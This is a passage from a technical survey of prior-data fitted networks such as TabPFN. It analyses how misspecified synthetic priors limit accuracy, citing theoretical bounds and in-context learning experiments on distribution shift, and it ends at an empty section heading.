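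Most practical priors are continuous and give each single function probability zero, so the bound must use the prior weight of a neighbourhood instead. Let W be the total prior weight of all mechanisms whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth is at most δ per row. The expected total excess is then at most log(1/W) + nδ. A smaller δ reduces nδ but also shrinks the neighbourhood, which raises log(1/W). For a polynomial with four unknown coefficients, the bound at the best choice of δ grows like 2 log n, so the excess per row still goes to zero.

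### The floor when the weight is zero

If the prior gives the real mechanism weight w = 0, log(1/w) is infinite, and the posterior can only give weight to mechanisms that the prior allows. Each new row changes the log odds of mechanism f against mechanism g by D(g) − D(f) on average, where D(f) is the divergence of f from the truth, averaged over the real inputs. The odds in favour of the closer mechanism therefore grow exponentially with the number of rows.

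For a finite list, the weighted sum above cannot exceed its largest pₖ, so the Bayesian predictor's total loss is at least that of whichever mechanism fits best in hindsight. With many rows, the excess loss is therefore at least about nD*, where D* is the smallest divergence on the list. By the earlier argument, the excess is at most nD* + log(1/w*) on average, where w* is the closest mechanism's weight, so the excess per row approaches D*. Nagler (2023), in *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, proves a version for infinite families: the posterior predictive distribution converges to the closest mechanism that the prior allows, provided that this mechanism is unique and the prior satisfies a technical condition on how it spreads its weight.

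When the noise is Gaussian with a known standard deviation σ, D(f) is the mean squared difference between f and the true function, divided by 2σ². The closest function is then the least-squares fit.

Suppose the truth is y = x², the inputs are uniform between −1 and 1, and the prior contains only straight lines a + bx. The averages of x, x², x³ and x⁴ over this range are 0, 1/3, 0 and 1/5. The mean squared difference is

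E[(x² − a − bx)²] = 1/5 − 2a/3 + a² + b²/3,

which is smallest at b = 0 and a = 1/3. The best line is the constant 1/3, and the remaining squared error is 1/5 − 1/9 = 4/45, or about 0.089. This equals the variance of x² itself, so the prediction does not use x at all. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the prior on the coefficients is vague, the squared error (not counting noise) is about 0.091 after 100 rows and 0.089 after 10,000.

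Meanwhile, the posterior becomes very narrow. After 10,000 rows, its standard deviation for the line's height at x = 0 is 0.001, although the line is 0.33 too high there.

The floor also depends on where the inputs lie. If they are uniform between 0 and 1, the best line is x − 1/6 and the squared error is only 1/180, a sixteenth as large, because half of a parabola is nearly straight. Neither line extrapolates well, though. At x = 2, where the true value is 4, the first line predicts 0.33 and the second predicts 1.83.

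When two mechanisms in the prior tie for closest to the real one, excess loss can rise with more data instead of levelling off at a floor. Suppose a coin is fair, but the prior contains only coins with a 20% or 80% chance of heads, equally weighted. The first prediction is 50%, which is correct. Each head multiplies the odds of the 80% coin by four and each tail divides them by four, so a lead of two heads moves the prediction to 76%. After 100 tosses, heads or tails typically leads by about eight, and the predictor puts almost all its probability on one of the two wrong coins. Its excess loss has then risen from zero to about 0.22 nats a toss.

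### Wrong weights, missing columns and noise

*Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (Jeon and Van Roy, 2024) gives a general bound that covers both a misweighted prior and an incomplete one. The bound uses a stand-in for the true parameter, whose distribution has the same support as the prior. It limits the average excess loss over T rows to the sum of three terms. The first is the loss from predicting with the stand-in instead of the true parameter. The second is the divergence between the stand-in's distribution and the prior, divided by T. The third is the loss from having to learn the stand-in from data, which vanishes as T grows. The bound holds for every possible stand-in, so the one that minimizes the sum gives the tightest bound.

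If the prior allows everything that can occur and only the weights are wrong, the true parameter can serve as its own stand-in, which makes the first term zero. The average extra loss then shrinks as 1/T. For example, if real slopes follow a standard normal distribution but the prior centres them on 3 instead of 0, the total extra loss is at most 4.5 nats.

A prior that ignores a relevant column can cause error that more data does not remove. In Jeon and Van Roy's example, the label is a weighted sum of d independent inputs plus noise with standard deviation σ, and the prior fixes the last weight at zero. An excess log loss of 1/(2dσ²) per row then remains, however many rows the model sees. With ten inputs and σ = 0.1, that is 5 nats per row.

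They also found that a second error in the prior can reduce the damage from the first. If the prior overestimates the noise by exactly the variance that the missing input contributes, the remaining excess falls to ½ log(1 + 1/(dσ²)), or 1.2 nats in the same case. The predictions have the same centres as before but are less overconfident. The x² example works the same way. With σ = 0.1, the floor is 4.4 nats a row if the prior fixes the noise at its true level, and 1.1 if the prior also allows the larger noise level that best fits the data. A synthetic prior that varies the amount of noise therefore limits log loss even when all of its functions are wrong, but it leaves the squared error at 0.089.

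The error floor that remains when the prior excludes the real mechanism can also be too low to matter. Jeon and Van Roy study infinitely wide neural networks, which are outside any prior over finite networks, and show that networks with n hidden units can approximate them to within a mean squared error of 10/n.

### Gaussian processes have no floor here, but they can learn slowly

A draw from a Gaussian process with an RBF or Matérn kernel has probability zero of being exactly x². But it has a positive probability of staying within any given distance ε of x² over the whole range from −1 to 1, and the same is true of any other continuous function. The bound for neighbourhoods then gives an excess per row of at most

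log(1/W)/n + ε²/(2σ²),

where W is the probability of staying that close. The first part vanishes as rows accumulate, and ε can be as small as desired, so there is no floor. The prior still has the wrong smoothness, since x² has derivatives of every order and a Matérn draw has only a few. The cost of that error is slower learning.

*Rates of contraction of posterior distributions based on Gaussian process priors* (van der Vaart and van Zanten, 2008) shows that how fast a Gaussian process learns depends on the probability that a draw stays close to zero and on how well the kernel's own function space can approximate the truth. Brownian motion paths, for example, are about as rough as Matérn draws with ν = 1/2, and over an interval of length 1 they stay within ε of zero with a probability of roughly exp(−1.23/ε²). The negative log of that probability is about 123 nats for ε = 0.1 and 12,300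 nats for ε = 0.01. Staying close to x² between 0 and 1, instead of zero, adds at most 0.67 nats, so nearly all of the total comes from ruling out wiggles. The first part of the bound scales as 1/(nε²) and the second as ε², so the best ε shrinks only as n^(−1/4).

For Matérn priors, the typical error shrinks as n to the power −min(ν, β)/(2ν + d), a general result restated in *Posterior Contraction Rates for Matérn Gaussian Processes on Riemannian Manifolds* (2023). In this formula, ν is the smoothness of the prior, β is the smoothness of the true function, and d is the number of inputs. According to *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025), the posterior mean converges at the same rate. The table applies the formula to one input, with the error measured at the context inputs.

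| Prior | Rate if the truth is very smooth | Rows needed for a tenth of the error | Rate if β = 1/2 | Rows needed for a tenth of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matérn, ν = 1/2 | n^(−1/4) | 10,000 times as many | n^(−1/4) | 10,000 times as many |
| Matérn, ν = 3/2 | n^(−3/8) | 464 times as many | n^(−1/8) | 100 million times as many |
| Matérn, ν = 5/2 | n^(−5/12) | 251 times as many | n^(−1/12) | A trillion times as many |

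Error falls fastest with added data when the prior is exactly as smooth as the true function. If the prior is too rough, more data is needed to reach the same accuracy. A prior that is too smooth is much more harmful, because the error can fall so slowly that it seems to have stopped falling at any realistic number of rows.

The RBF kernel is the extreme case. For functions in its own function space, *Frequentist Regret Analysis of Gaussian Process Thompson Sampling via Fractional Posteriors* (2026) derives a rate of n^(−1/2), up to a power of log n, so cutting the error to a tenth takes about 100 times as many rows. But *Posterior contraction in Gaussian process regression using Wasserstein approximations* (2015) notes that draws from an RBF prior are too smooth to model rougher functions, and that a suitable random length scale largely fixes this. The posterior can then shorten the length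 scale as evidence of roughness accumulates, so the learning rate adapts to the true function. *Posterior Concentration for Gaussian Process Priors under Rescaled and Hierarchical Matérn* (2023) similarly shows that when a Matérn prior is smoother than the true function, shrinking the length scale at the right speed as n grows restores the best possible rate. These results give developers a theoretical reason, besides the practical one of variety, to draw the length scale at random for each training function.

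### When the columns mislead

The derivations so far assume that the inputs reveal nothing about the function relating them to the label. That assumption generally fails for structural causal models, which generate the inputs and the label together. *Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Kobialka, Hülskamp and colleagues, 2026) proves that it fails even for a simple linear Gaussian causal model with a randomly chosen label, and that it usually fails when generators are mixed.

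When inputs and labels are linked in this way, the posterior favours the mechanism that best explains the whole table. This is harmless in the long run if the prior contains the true mechanism, but otherwise the mechanism with the best overall fit may predict labels poorly. Suppose the prior contains only two mechanisms, both equally likely. The first has the right rule for the labels but describes the distribution of the columns badly, which lowers its log-likelihood by 0.5 nats per row. The second describes the columns perfectly but has the wrong rule for the labels, which lowers its log-likelihood by only 0.1 nats per row. The second therefore gains 0.4 nats per row relative to the first, so after 50 rows the odds in its favour are almost 500 million to one, and the predictions follow the wrong rule.

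Kobialka and colleagues prove that the resulting loss can be arbitrarily large. If inputs and function are independent in the prior, the posterior instead converges to the best label rule available. This is an argument against causal-graph priors, but not a decisive one, because the link between inputs and function also lets a model learn from unlabelled rows. Their model, SemiTabICL, used such rows to become more accurate than a matched model without them. Whether the link helps or hurts on a real table depends on whether the real columns and labels are related as they are in the prior.

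### Trained networks outside their training contexts

Everything above concerns the exact posterior predictive distribution, but in a trained network, contexts that almost never occurred in pretraining have had almost no influence on the weights. The 2025 version of TabPFN was trained on about 100 million datasets. A type of function with a prior weight of one in a million would have appeared about 100 times, while one with a weight of one in a trillion would almost certainly never have appeared. The difference is small for exact Bayesian prediction, since the bound rises only from 13.8 to 27.6 nats, but the network may have learned nothing specific about the rarer type.

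The noise level affects how much data from a foreign function differs from the network's pretraining contexts. If a network trained only on noisy straight lines is given 20 points from x² with a noise standard deviation of 1, the best line fits the points only 0.9 nats worse than the parabola does. Similar contexts are common in pretraining, so the network will probably give the straight-line answer, with an error close to the floor. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the gap is 89 nats, so the points are roughly 10³⁹ times less likely under the best line than under the parabola, and no feasible pretraining run would contain a context like this. Two networks with the same training loss could then give quite different predictions, either better or worse than the exact posterior's.

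Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, turn this distinction into an exact accounting. They compare a network's loss on real tasks with that of an oracle that knows each task's true mechanism, and split the excess into five terms. Let λ be the share of real tasks that reweighting the prior could produce. Then

excess = coverage + λ(amortization + context + transport) + (1 − λ) × off-support.

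| Term | What it measures | Can it be negative? |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | How far the real tasks are from the closest ones the prior allows | No |
| Amortization | The network's gap to the exact posterior, averaged over the prior | No |
| Context | What even the exact posterior loses because the context is finite | No |
| Transport | The effect of real tasks occurring in different proportions than in the prior | Yes |
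| Off-support | The network's excess on tasks outside the prior, relative to the closest allowed task | Yes |

Pretraining directly controls only the amortization term. To measure it, Hülskamp and colleagues trained a large tabular model on a prior whose label functions were small random networks, with input columns from a realistic generator. They approximated the exact posterior by running 24 long random-sampling chains for each task. The sampled posterior predicted slightly better than the network, and the gap was largest at context sizes that were rare in pretraining. In their larger experiments, separately trained networks continued to disagree with each other even as the networks grew.

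The off-support term can be negative because a network may generalise better than its prior, as in the regression experiments described earlier. Hülskamp and colleagues expect networks to disagree more as real tasks move away from the prior. Disagreement would then be a useful but imperfect warning sign, since networks can also share the same error.

The share λ is a crude measure because it counts a single fixed function, such as x², as entirely outside a Gaussian process prior. The function has probability zero under that prior, yet the exact posterior learns it with no error floor.

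### Bias that more rows do not remove

A network often receives more rows than any pretraining dataset had. The pretraining loss then gives no reason to think that the network still approximates the posterior for any prior. Nagler therefore drops the Bayesian interpretation and treats the frozen network as an ordinary predictor with many settings that were tuned during pretraining. Its error has two parts. Variance is how much the prediction changes from one random context to another, and bias is the difference between the average prediction and the truth.

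The variance result requires only that no single row has much influence. If changing one of n rows moves the prediction by at most a constant times n^(−α), random fluctuations shrink as n^(½−α), so they vanish as n grows when α is greater than ½. Nagler shows that a one-layer transformer satisfies this with α = 1 for any bounded inputs and weights, because attention averages over rows and gives each row at most a constant divided by n of the total weight. Even a network with useless weights would therefore become more stable with more data, so a score that improves with context size does not prove that the network has identified the function.

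Bias is harder to remove. If two mechanisms agree near the query point and differ elsewhere, an unbiased predictor must, with enough data, make the same prediction at that point for both, so it must ignore the labels of distant rows. Nagler proves that bias can vanish across a rich class of functions only if the predictor localises in this way.

A simple smoother illustrates the condition. It predicts x² at x = 0 by averaging the labels of all rows within a distance h. The average of x² over that window is h²/3, while the true value is 0. If h = 0.3, the bias is 0.03 however many rows there are. If h = 1, the window covers the whole range and the prediction is 1/3, the same as the best straight line gives. The bias disappears only if the window narrows as the number of rows grows.

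Standard attention does not narrow in this way. It can give more weight to rows that resemble the query, but once the transformer's weights are frozen, distant rows keep a fixed share of the influence in the limit of many rows. Nagler tested the prediction on the first TabPFN, using 500 simulated datasets with five normally distributed inputs and a class 1 probability of ½ + ½ sin(x₁ + … + x₅). The variance fell as 1/n. The squared bias fell until about 1,000 rows, roughly the largest size in pretraining, and then levelled off above zero. When Nagler gave the network only the rows nearest to each query, the bias kept falling past that point, and the variance was slightly higher.

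The theorem covers a single layer whose attention scores do not depend on the number of rows. It does not apply to a network that sharpens its attention as the context grows, so it does not establish a permanent bias in every current model. The theorem also complicates the case for simple priors. If the true function is a straight line, distant rows are useful, and a network trained on lines should use them. Training on more irregular functions should push a network towards local averaging, which protects it against functions outside its prior but requires more rows.

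### Treatment effects and other averages

A prior that predicts labels well can still bias an estimate of one number from a whole table, such as the average effect of a drug. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) calls this prior-induced confounding bias. Suppose treated patients do better than untreated ones by 1 unit, partly because healthier patients tend to get the treatment. If treatment effects have a standard deviation of 1 under the prior, but differences due to patient selection have a standard deviation of only 0.1, the posterior initially attributes 0.99 of the gap to the drug, even though the true share might be half. The patients' other columns can correct this, but only as fast as the posterior becomes accurate about how they relate to treatment and outcome.

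Melnychuk, Javurek and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Debiased Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Amortized Bayesian Semi-Parametric Inference*, analyse networks that output a distribution for such a number directly. They show that even a network that matches the exact posterior can learn the number as slowly as the functions it depends on. In the worst case, the errors in those functions all have the same sign, so they do not average out. If a function's error shrinks as n^(−1/4), the error of the average may shrink at the same rate, although standard corrected estimators can often reach n^(−1/2).

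The paper proposes two changes to pretraining. The first corrects the target that the network must predict. Suppose the target is the average income in a population where only some people report theirs. For each person, the correction starts with the income that the drawn mechanism predicts. If the person reported an income, it adds the prediction error (reported income minus predicted income) divided by the probability of reporting. It then averages the results over all people with random weights. If the mechanism predicts an average of 50, a quarter of people report, and their incomes average 56, the errors average 6 among those who report. Dividing by one quarter makes up for the missing three quarters, so the corrected average is about 56.

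During pretraining, a mechanism drawn from the prior generates each table. Given only the table, the distribution of that mechanism is the posterior. A network that learns to predict corrected targets therefore learns the distribution of corrected posterior draws, and the user needs no extra step.

The second change is to the prior, where each drawn mechanism is shifted by a random amount in the direction that makes the desired number hardest to estimate. In the income example, this moves incomes most where few people report them. The posterior can then vary enough in that direction for the data to correct the average.

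Under regularity conditions, either change reduces the main error to order n^(−1/2). A second error remains. In the income example, it depends on the product of two errors, one in predicted income and one in the estimated probability of reporting. If both shrink faster than n^(−1/4), their product is negligible compared with the main error.

To test the method, Melnychuk and colleagues trained standard and corrected networks to estimate average treatment effects, then evaluated them on simulated datasets with unusually strong confounding. The corrected networks often did better on tables with at least 1,024 rows when there were five covariates, and at least 2,048 rows when there were ten. They had no consistent advantage on smaller tables. The distance between every network's output and the ideal large-sample distribution grew with the number of rows, which suggests that the remaining errors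 were not negligible. These guarantees assume that the true mechanism is within the prior's support, so they apply when the prior gives that mechanism the wrong weight but do not remove the minimum error that results when the prior excludes it.

Melnychuk and colleagues also report that newer versions of TabPFN learn functions from an adapted version of the first TabPFN's prior more slowly than older versions do, and they suggest that more diverse priors are the cause. The mixture bound shows that this explanation is incomplete. If a newer prior contained the old one as a component with weight w, the exact posterior's total loss would be at most log(1/w) higher than under the old prior alone, which is too little to slow the rate permanently. The slowdown would have to come from newer priors that do not fully contain the old one, or from the networks. The versions differ in architecture and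 training as well as in their priors, so this comparison cannot separate the causes.

### The unknown weight

To apply any of these results to a real table, a developer needs to know how much weight the prior gives to mechanisms close to the real one. Developers can calculate this for a Gaussian process and a known function, but not for a prior made of random graphs. PFNs need only samples from the prior, which Müller and colleagues count among the method's main advantages, so developers can use priors whose probabilities nobody can compute. Nagler considers the causal-graph prior flexible enough to be "essentially nonparametric" but leaves its learning rate as an open question. Hülskamp and colleagues likewise write that measuring the prior terms in their decomposition "remains open".

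We cannot measure the weight directly from real data either. If a model's log loss on a real table is 0.40 nats a row, the table may be that noisy, or it may contain structure that the prior excludes. To separate the two, we would need to know the true mechanism. But the noise is the same for every model tested on the same rows, so it cancels in a comparison. If a second prior lowers the loss to 0.38 with the same architecture and training, at least 0.02 of the 0.40 was avoidable, although we would still not know how much of the remaining 0.38 is avoidable.

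## Controlled experiments with known training and test functions

Nobody can measure how much weight a synthetic prior gives to the mechanism behind a real table. But when researchers write both the training and test functions, they know exactly how the two differ. They can change one thing at a time, such as the scale of the inputs or the form of the function, and see when the predictions fail. Most of these experiments use small transformers and noiseless labels. Experiments from 2022 and 2023 defined the main questions, and work from 2025 onwards has revised several of their conclusions.

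### Learning a single function class

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a transformer with 9.5 million parameters on linear functions of 20 inputs. Each training sequence used a new weight vector w, and both w and the inputs came from a standard normal distribution. Training covered 32 million such functions. On the paper's error scale, always predicting zero gives an error of 1.

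With 20 unknown weights and no noise, least squares recovers the function exactly from 20 examples. The transformer's error was 0.02 at 20 examples and 0.0006 at 40. Memorisation can't explain errors this low, because using the best of the model's 32 million training vectors for each test function would have given an error of around 0.2.

The same training method worked for three more complex classes of functions, with a separate model trained on each. The errors below are for new functions from each model's training class.

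| Function class (20 inputs) | Context rows | Transformer | Standard method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, with 3 nonzero weights | 10 | 0.09 | 0.08 (lasso, a regression method that favours few nonzero weights) |
| Decision trees of depth 4 | 100 | 0.12 | 0.62 (XGBoost, which fits many small trees) |
| Neural networks with 100 hidden units | 100 | 0.17 | 0.17 (a network of the same shape, fitted to the context) |

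The large gap on trees mostly reflects regularities the transformer learned in training. Every tree in the experiment split its inputs at zero, so the transformer could learn that threshold in advance, whereas XGBoost had to estimate thresholds from 100 rows. When Garg and colleagues gave XGBoost only the sign of each input, its error fell to 0.31, closing about three-fifths of the gap. Other fixed features of the trees, such as their depth, may account for some of the rest.

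### Rescaled inputs and coefficients

Garg and colleagues then tested the linear model on two kinds of shift. In the first, the query differs from the context. For example, they gave all the context inputs the same pattern of positive and negative signs, while the query almost always had a different pattern. The error at 40 examples rose only to 0.004. Copying the labels of nearby examples would have produced a much larger error, so the model was not using that method.

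In the other kind, the whole dataset differs from those in training. The model performed well when all the inputs lay in a random ten-dimensional subspace. It also handled noisy labels about as well as least squares did, although its training labels had no noise. When a few directions dominated the inputs, it matched least squares up to ten examples, but then its error stopped falling.

Multiplying the function's weights by three produces exactly the same labels as multiplying the inputs by three, but the error at 40 examples was 0.028 in the first case and 0.58 in the second. Dividing the inputs by three also raised the error, to 0.30. The size of the labels was therefore not the main problem. These results agree with the earlier calculation for linear attention, in which the model's learned weights depend on the variance of the training inputs and stay fixed at test time.

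Three years later, a test on polynomials gave a harsher picture of coefficient scaling. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, trained a separate transformer for each polynomial degree from 1 to 6, with the same layout as Garg's model. The inputs and all the coefficients came from a uniform distribution between −1 and 1. On new polynomials from this distribution, the errors were close to zero for every degree. At test time, the researchers kept the inputs as they were and drew the coefficients from between −σ and σ. For degree 1, the results were as follows. (The last column divides the error by the average squared label, which for these functions is 4σ²/9.)

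| σ | Mean squared error | Share of the average squared label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000009 | 0.002% |
| 2 | 0.04 | 2% |
| 3 | 0.62 | 16% |
| 5 | 4.29 | 39% |
| 10 | 27.06 | 61% |

Least squares is exact at every σ. Kernel ridge regression with a polynomial kernel had an error of only 0.0023 at σ = 10. The curves for the other degrees looked much like the degree 1 curve.

Tripling the coefficients did much more damage here than in Garg's experiment, and one likely reason is the shape of the training distributions. Garg's training used a normal distribution, which is unbounded, so a few labels in every thousand were still three or more standard deviations from zero. Here the coefficients were uniform, so no degree-1 label in training could exceed 2 in absolute value. If this explanation is right, a synthetic prior should draw its scales from long-tailed distributions instead of fixed ranges.

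Naim and colleagues attribute the errors outside the training range to the architecture, and they prove part of this claim. Most transformers normalise each item's representation just before the output layer. This puts a fixed limit on the size of a prediction, so the model can't follow any non-constant polynomial over an unlimited range. But removing this step and retraining didn't help. The new model was just as accurate within the training range, but its error at σ = 10 was 36.

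Their second explanation is that the model attends to too few items to fit a function to its context. When they moved the query far outside the training range, attention in the first layer concentrated on very few items, the equivalent of about 1.8 at σ = 9. However, the failure remained when they retrained with flatter attention and with several other attention rules. Concentration accompanies the failure, but these tests give little reason to think it is the main cause.

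Practical tabular models usually rescale each dataset first, which should remove most differences of this sort. Naim and colleagues tried a version of this, dividing the labels in each context by their own scale and then multiplying the prediction by that scale. This changed the size of the errors but not the overall pattern. They also found the same kind of degradation in a task modelled on TabPFN's training, with ten inputs and nonlinear functions. Rescaling is still worth doing, but these results suggest it may not be enough on its own.

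### Choosing between classes and combining them

A practical prior mixes many function classes, so a model has to infer the class from the context. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, tested this with the same architecture and about a billion training sequences. Half the sequences came from linear functions with 20 nonzero weights and half from linear functions with two. With 16 context rows, the model trained on this mixture did about as well on each class as a model trained only on that class. Models trained on only one class did poorly on the other.

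The small increase in error from mixing agrees with the earlier bound for exact prediction, which limits the total excess loss to 0.69 nats for a class with half the prior weight.

On functions with around four nonzero weights, the mixed model's predictions fell between those of the two specialists, which raised the possibility that transformers can blend the classes they know. Yadlowsky and colleagues tested this by training a model on one-input functions, either straight lines or cosine waves, and then giving it weighted sums of the two. Its predictions were reasonable when one part dominated the sum, but erratic and a poor fit to the context when both parts mattered. A model trained only on lines behaved more sensibly, drawing roughly the best-fitting line, as an exact predictor with a misspecified prior would.

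If the training labels contain no noise, the exact Bayesian posterior is undefined for sums of a line and a cosine, because after a few points every line and practically every cosine has a likelihood of zero. This can't fully explain the results, because Yadlowsky and colleagues found similar ones with noisy labels. With noise, the exact predictor would settle on the closest line or cosine. The trained network would not necessarily do the same, because its training data almost never included a context that both classes fit so badly.

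They also tested functions that were in the prior but very rare. The cosine frequencies in training averaged 1, and only about 100 of the billion sequences had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. The model predicted well at moderately unusual frequencies but failed at extreme ones. An exact predictor would have predicted these well too, because the same bound limits its total excess loss to about 16 nats. This is the clearest experimental example of a network failing to learn functions that its prior contains.

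Two other results make the failure on sums look less general. In Garg's experiments, the model trained on random neural networks also predicted linear functions, with an error of 0.01 after 100 examples. It had not trained on linear functions specifically, but a network with 100 hidden units can closely approximate one. A new function class is therefore less of a problem when functions from the training class can approximate those in the new one.

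In a direct follow-up, *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used four base functions (sin x, cos x, sin 2x and cos 2x), each multiplied by a random number. They trained one model on these four and sin 3x. For a second model, they replaced sin 3x with sums of sin x and sin 2x, and kept the amount of training the same. They then tested both models on sums of the other pairs and on sums of all four functions. After 31 to 40 context points, the average squared error on the six unseen combinations was 0.051 for the first model and 0.0017 for the second.

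So a single kind of sum in training reduced the error on other sums about 30-fold. The exact Bayesian predictor would gain nothing comparable, because its prior would still give the other sums a probability of zero. The second model seems to have learned something about addition that it could apply to functions it had only seen separately. (It gained nothing on sums of sin x and cos x, which the first model already predicted well.)

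Products were harder. On the product of all four functions, the model trained without products had an error of 0.051, no better than random guessing. Adding one kind of product to the training data lowered the error to 0.0099, and adding four kinds lowered it to 0.0070. These findings support priors that combine functions freely, as TabICLv2's does. TabICLv2 should handle a new combination much better than a model trained on a list of separate classes.

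### How much of a class the training must cover

Training can't include every function, even within one class. Garg and colleagues trained a model on linear functions with only 10,000 distinct weight vectors, reused with new inputs. Its error on new weight vectors was close to that of a model trained without this limit.

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* varied the number of training weight vectors much more systematically, using linear functions of eight inputs with noisy labels and up to 16 examples. The training vectors and the new vectors used for testing came from the same normal distribution. The reference points are two exact predictors, the Bayesian predictor for the training vectors and the best possible predictor for the full normal distribution. The latter is ridge regression, a version of least squares that shrinks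 the weights towards zero.

With up to about 64 vectors on the list, the transformer behaved like the first predictor and failed on new vectors. Longer lists moved it towards ridge regression. The effect of more training on a fixed list changed at a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 vectors. More training made the model specialise in the listed vectors when the list was below this threshold, but brought it closer to ridge regression when the list was above it, even though specialising would have lowered the training loss.

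The threshold grew slowly with the number of inputs, from roughly 2¹⁴ vectors with 8 inputs to 2¹⁵ with 16 and 2¹⁶ with 32. This is encouraging, because the number of vectors needed for even coverage of all directions grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Weight decay, which penalises large network weights during training, lowered the threshold but made the predictions worse. A smaller transformer had a lower threshold, between 2¹¹ and 2¹², so larger models may need more variety before they stop memorising.

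The length of the list is probably not the limiting factor for models like TabPFN, since their training programs draw a new function for every dataset. The experiment also tested only new vectors from the same distribution as the listed ones, so the model had to fill in the gaps between training functions but didn't have to handle a region that the prior leaves out.

In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) deliberately left a region of functions out of training. The functions were linear, with ten inputs and weight vectors of length 1, so each function corresponds to a point on a sphere. They chose one point as a pole, trained each model only on points within some angle of it, and tested the models on the whole sphere.

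For training angles below about 120°, the models predicted well inside the training region and worse outside it. From about 120° upwards, they did almost equally well everywhere, including on test directions 175° from the pole, at least 55° from anything the 120° model was trained on. The exact Bayesian predictor can't do this. With noisy labels, the change came at about 135°.

The omitted region is smaller than these angles suggest. In ten dimensions, directions within 120° of a pole cover 94% of the sphere, and those within 135° cover more than 99%, so the models generalized from a nearly complete set of functions to the small part that was missing. In three dimensions, however, a 120° region covers only 75% of the sphere, and the change still came at about 120°. The change therefore seems to depend on how far the training functions reach in each direction, not on what share of all functions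 they include.

Goddard and colleagues also trained 480 models with different combinations of angle and number of training vectors. Models trained on few vectors failed even inside the training region. Models trained on many vectors from a narrow region succeeded only in that region, and only models trained on many vectors from a wide region succeeded on the whole sphere. They found similar transitions for a classification task, at about 135°, and for small neural networks with three inputs. For the networks, the angle was about 60° or 135° depending on how they drew the parameters, so there is no universal threshold.

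This result is consistent with the failure on sums of lines and cosines because, as Goddard and colleagues point out, all of their test functions were still linear. A model that has learned something like least squares can handle any of them, whereas a sum of a line and a cosine follows a rule that was absent from training. They also cite an experiment in which transformers failed on weight vectors at right angles to all those in training. The rule stayed the same, but the model never had to use certain directions during training. Staying within the same function class therefore does not ensure good predictions.

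### Optimising functions from unfamiliar kernels

The most favorable result involves a larger change of function between training and testing. In *ExPT*, Nguyen, Agrawal and Grover (2023) trained a model on 256,000 functions from Gaussian processes with an RBF kernel and tested it on functions from Matérn, linear, cosine and periodic kernels. Each function had 32 inputs between −3 and 3. The model works in the opposite direction from a PFN. It takes a context and a desired label, and proposes inputs that should produce that label.

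For each test function, the researchers sampled 20,000 points and built the context from 100 points in the lowest-scoring fifth. They then asked the model to propose inputs that would reach the highest value in the sample. On all four kernels, the best proposal scored far above anything in the context and close to that highest value. The scores also improved during pretraining, so some of what the model learned from RBF functions transferred to the other kernels.

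It is hard to tell how much, because the test was lenient. The model received the highest value as an input, and the reported score was the best of 256 proposals. Scores run from 0 for the worst of the 20,000 points to 1 for the best. If a function's values are roughly normally distributed, the best point in the context scores about 0.40, and the best of 256 random inputs scores about 0.85. Random search would therefore also score far above the best context point and fairly close to the maximum.

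The linear functions weren't entirely new to the model either. The length scales in training ran from 5 to 10, which is long for inputs between −3 and 3. By a rough calculation, at a length scale of 7.5 a linear trend accounts for more than a third of an RBF function's variation across the input range. Cosine and periodic functions are less like the training functions, so the results on those kernels are better evidence of transfer.

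Finding good inputs is in some ways clearly an easier test than predicting values. A search needs only the order of the values, so a predictor that always outputs half of the true value would find the best input every time despite its large errors. The search also needs to succeed in only one good region, while a prediction test averages over all regions.

It is harder in another respect, because the best inputs usually lie outside the context, and a search that follows a model's predictions tends to find inputs whose values the model overestimates. Nguyen and colleagues saw this on a robot-design task, where they built a second version of their model to predict values and searched for inputs with high predictions. Its median score was 0.31, compared with 0.92 for the version that proposes inputs directly. This comparison measures how well each version supports a search, not how accurate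 the predicted values were at ordinary query points.

The kernel experiment therefore doesn't conflict with the failures on polynomials and sums. A model could propose good inputs for a periodic function and still predict its values badly, and the published scores don't show whether its predictions were accurate. One could test this by training an ordinary PFN on RBF functions and comparing its errors on the other four kernels with those of the exact predictor for each kernel.

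### From small models to large ones

All of these models are tiny by current standards, and the evidence on whether larger ones would do better is mixed. Garg and colleagues found that larger models usually made smaller errors under shift, even when their errors on ordinary test data barely changed. But a small transformer given more capacity needed more functions before it stopped memorising, and Goddard and colleagues found the same 120° threshold with two, three and ten layers.

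The largest model in these experiments is LLaMA-3, a language model pretrained on a huge amount of text. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned it to predict functions such as |x| and x², then tested it on functions made by applying one to the output of another. Despite its extensive pretraining, it failed unless the fine-tuning data included a few such compositions, in which case it could predict others too. This agrees with the results from small models, although a language model fine-tuned on functions differs from a large model trained on a broad synthetic prior.

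Limits such as 120° or twice the training coefficients each describe one architecture trained on one prior, so we shouldn't expect the exact thresholds to carry over to tabular models. The small transformers read their examples as an ordered sequence and mostly train on clean labels from one or two function classes. Tabular models treat rows as an unordered set, rescale the columns, and learn from priors with many kinds of function and noise.

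The failures are still useful as counterexamples because they show that a model can be almost perfect on new draws from its prior without having learned a general method such as least squares, even when that method would solve every training task. Developers therefore can't infer from a low loss on held-out synthetic data how the model will behave on anything else. They can easily add test functions that the prior leaves out, such as new combinations, extreme frequencies or larger coefficients, and find at least some of the gaps before users do.

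Experiments on clean functions can reveal a model's weaknesses, but measuring how often users will run into them requires real datasets. A failure on sums of lines and cosines, for example, would matter a great deal for monthly sales with a trend and a yearly cycle, but hardly at all for a table of blood tests.

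## Experiments that change only the prior and test on real data

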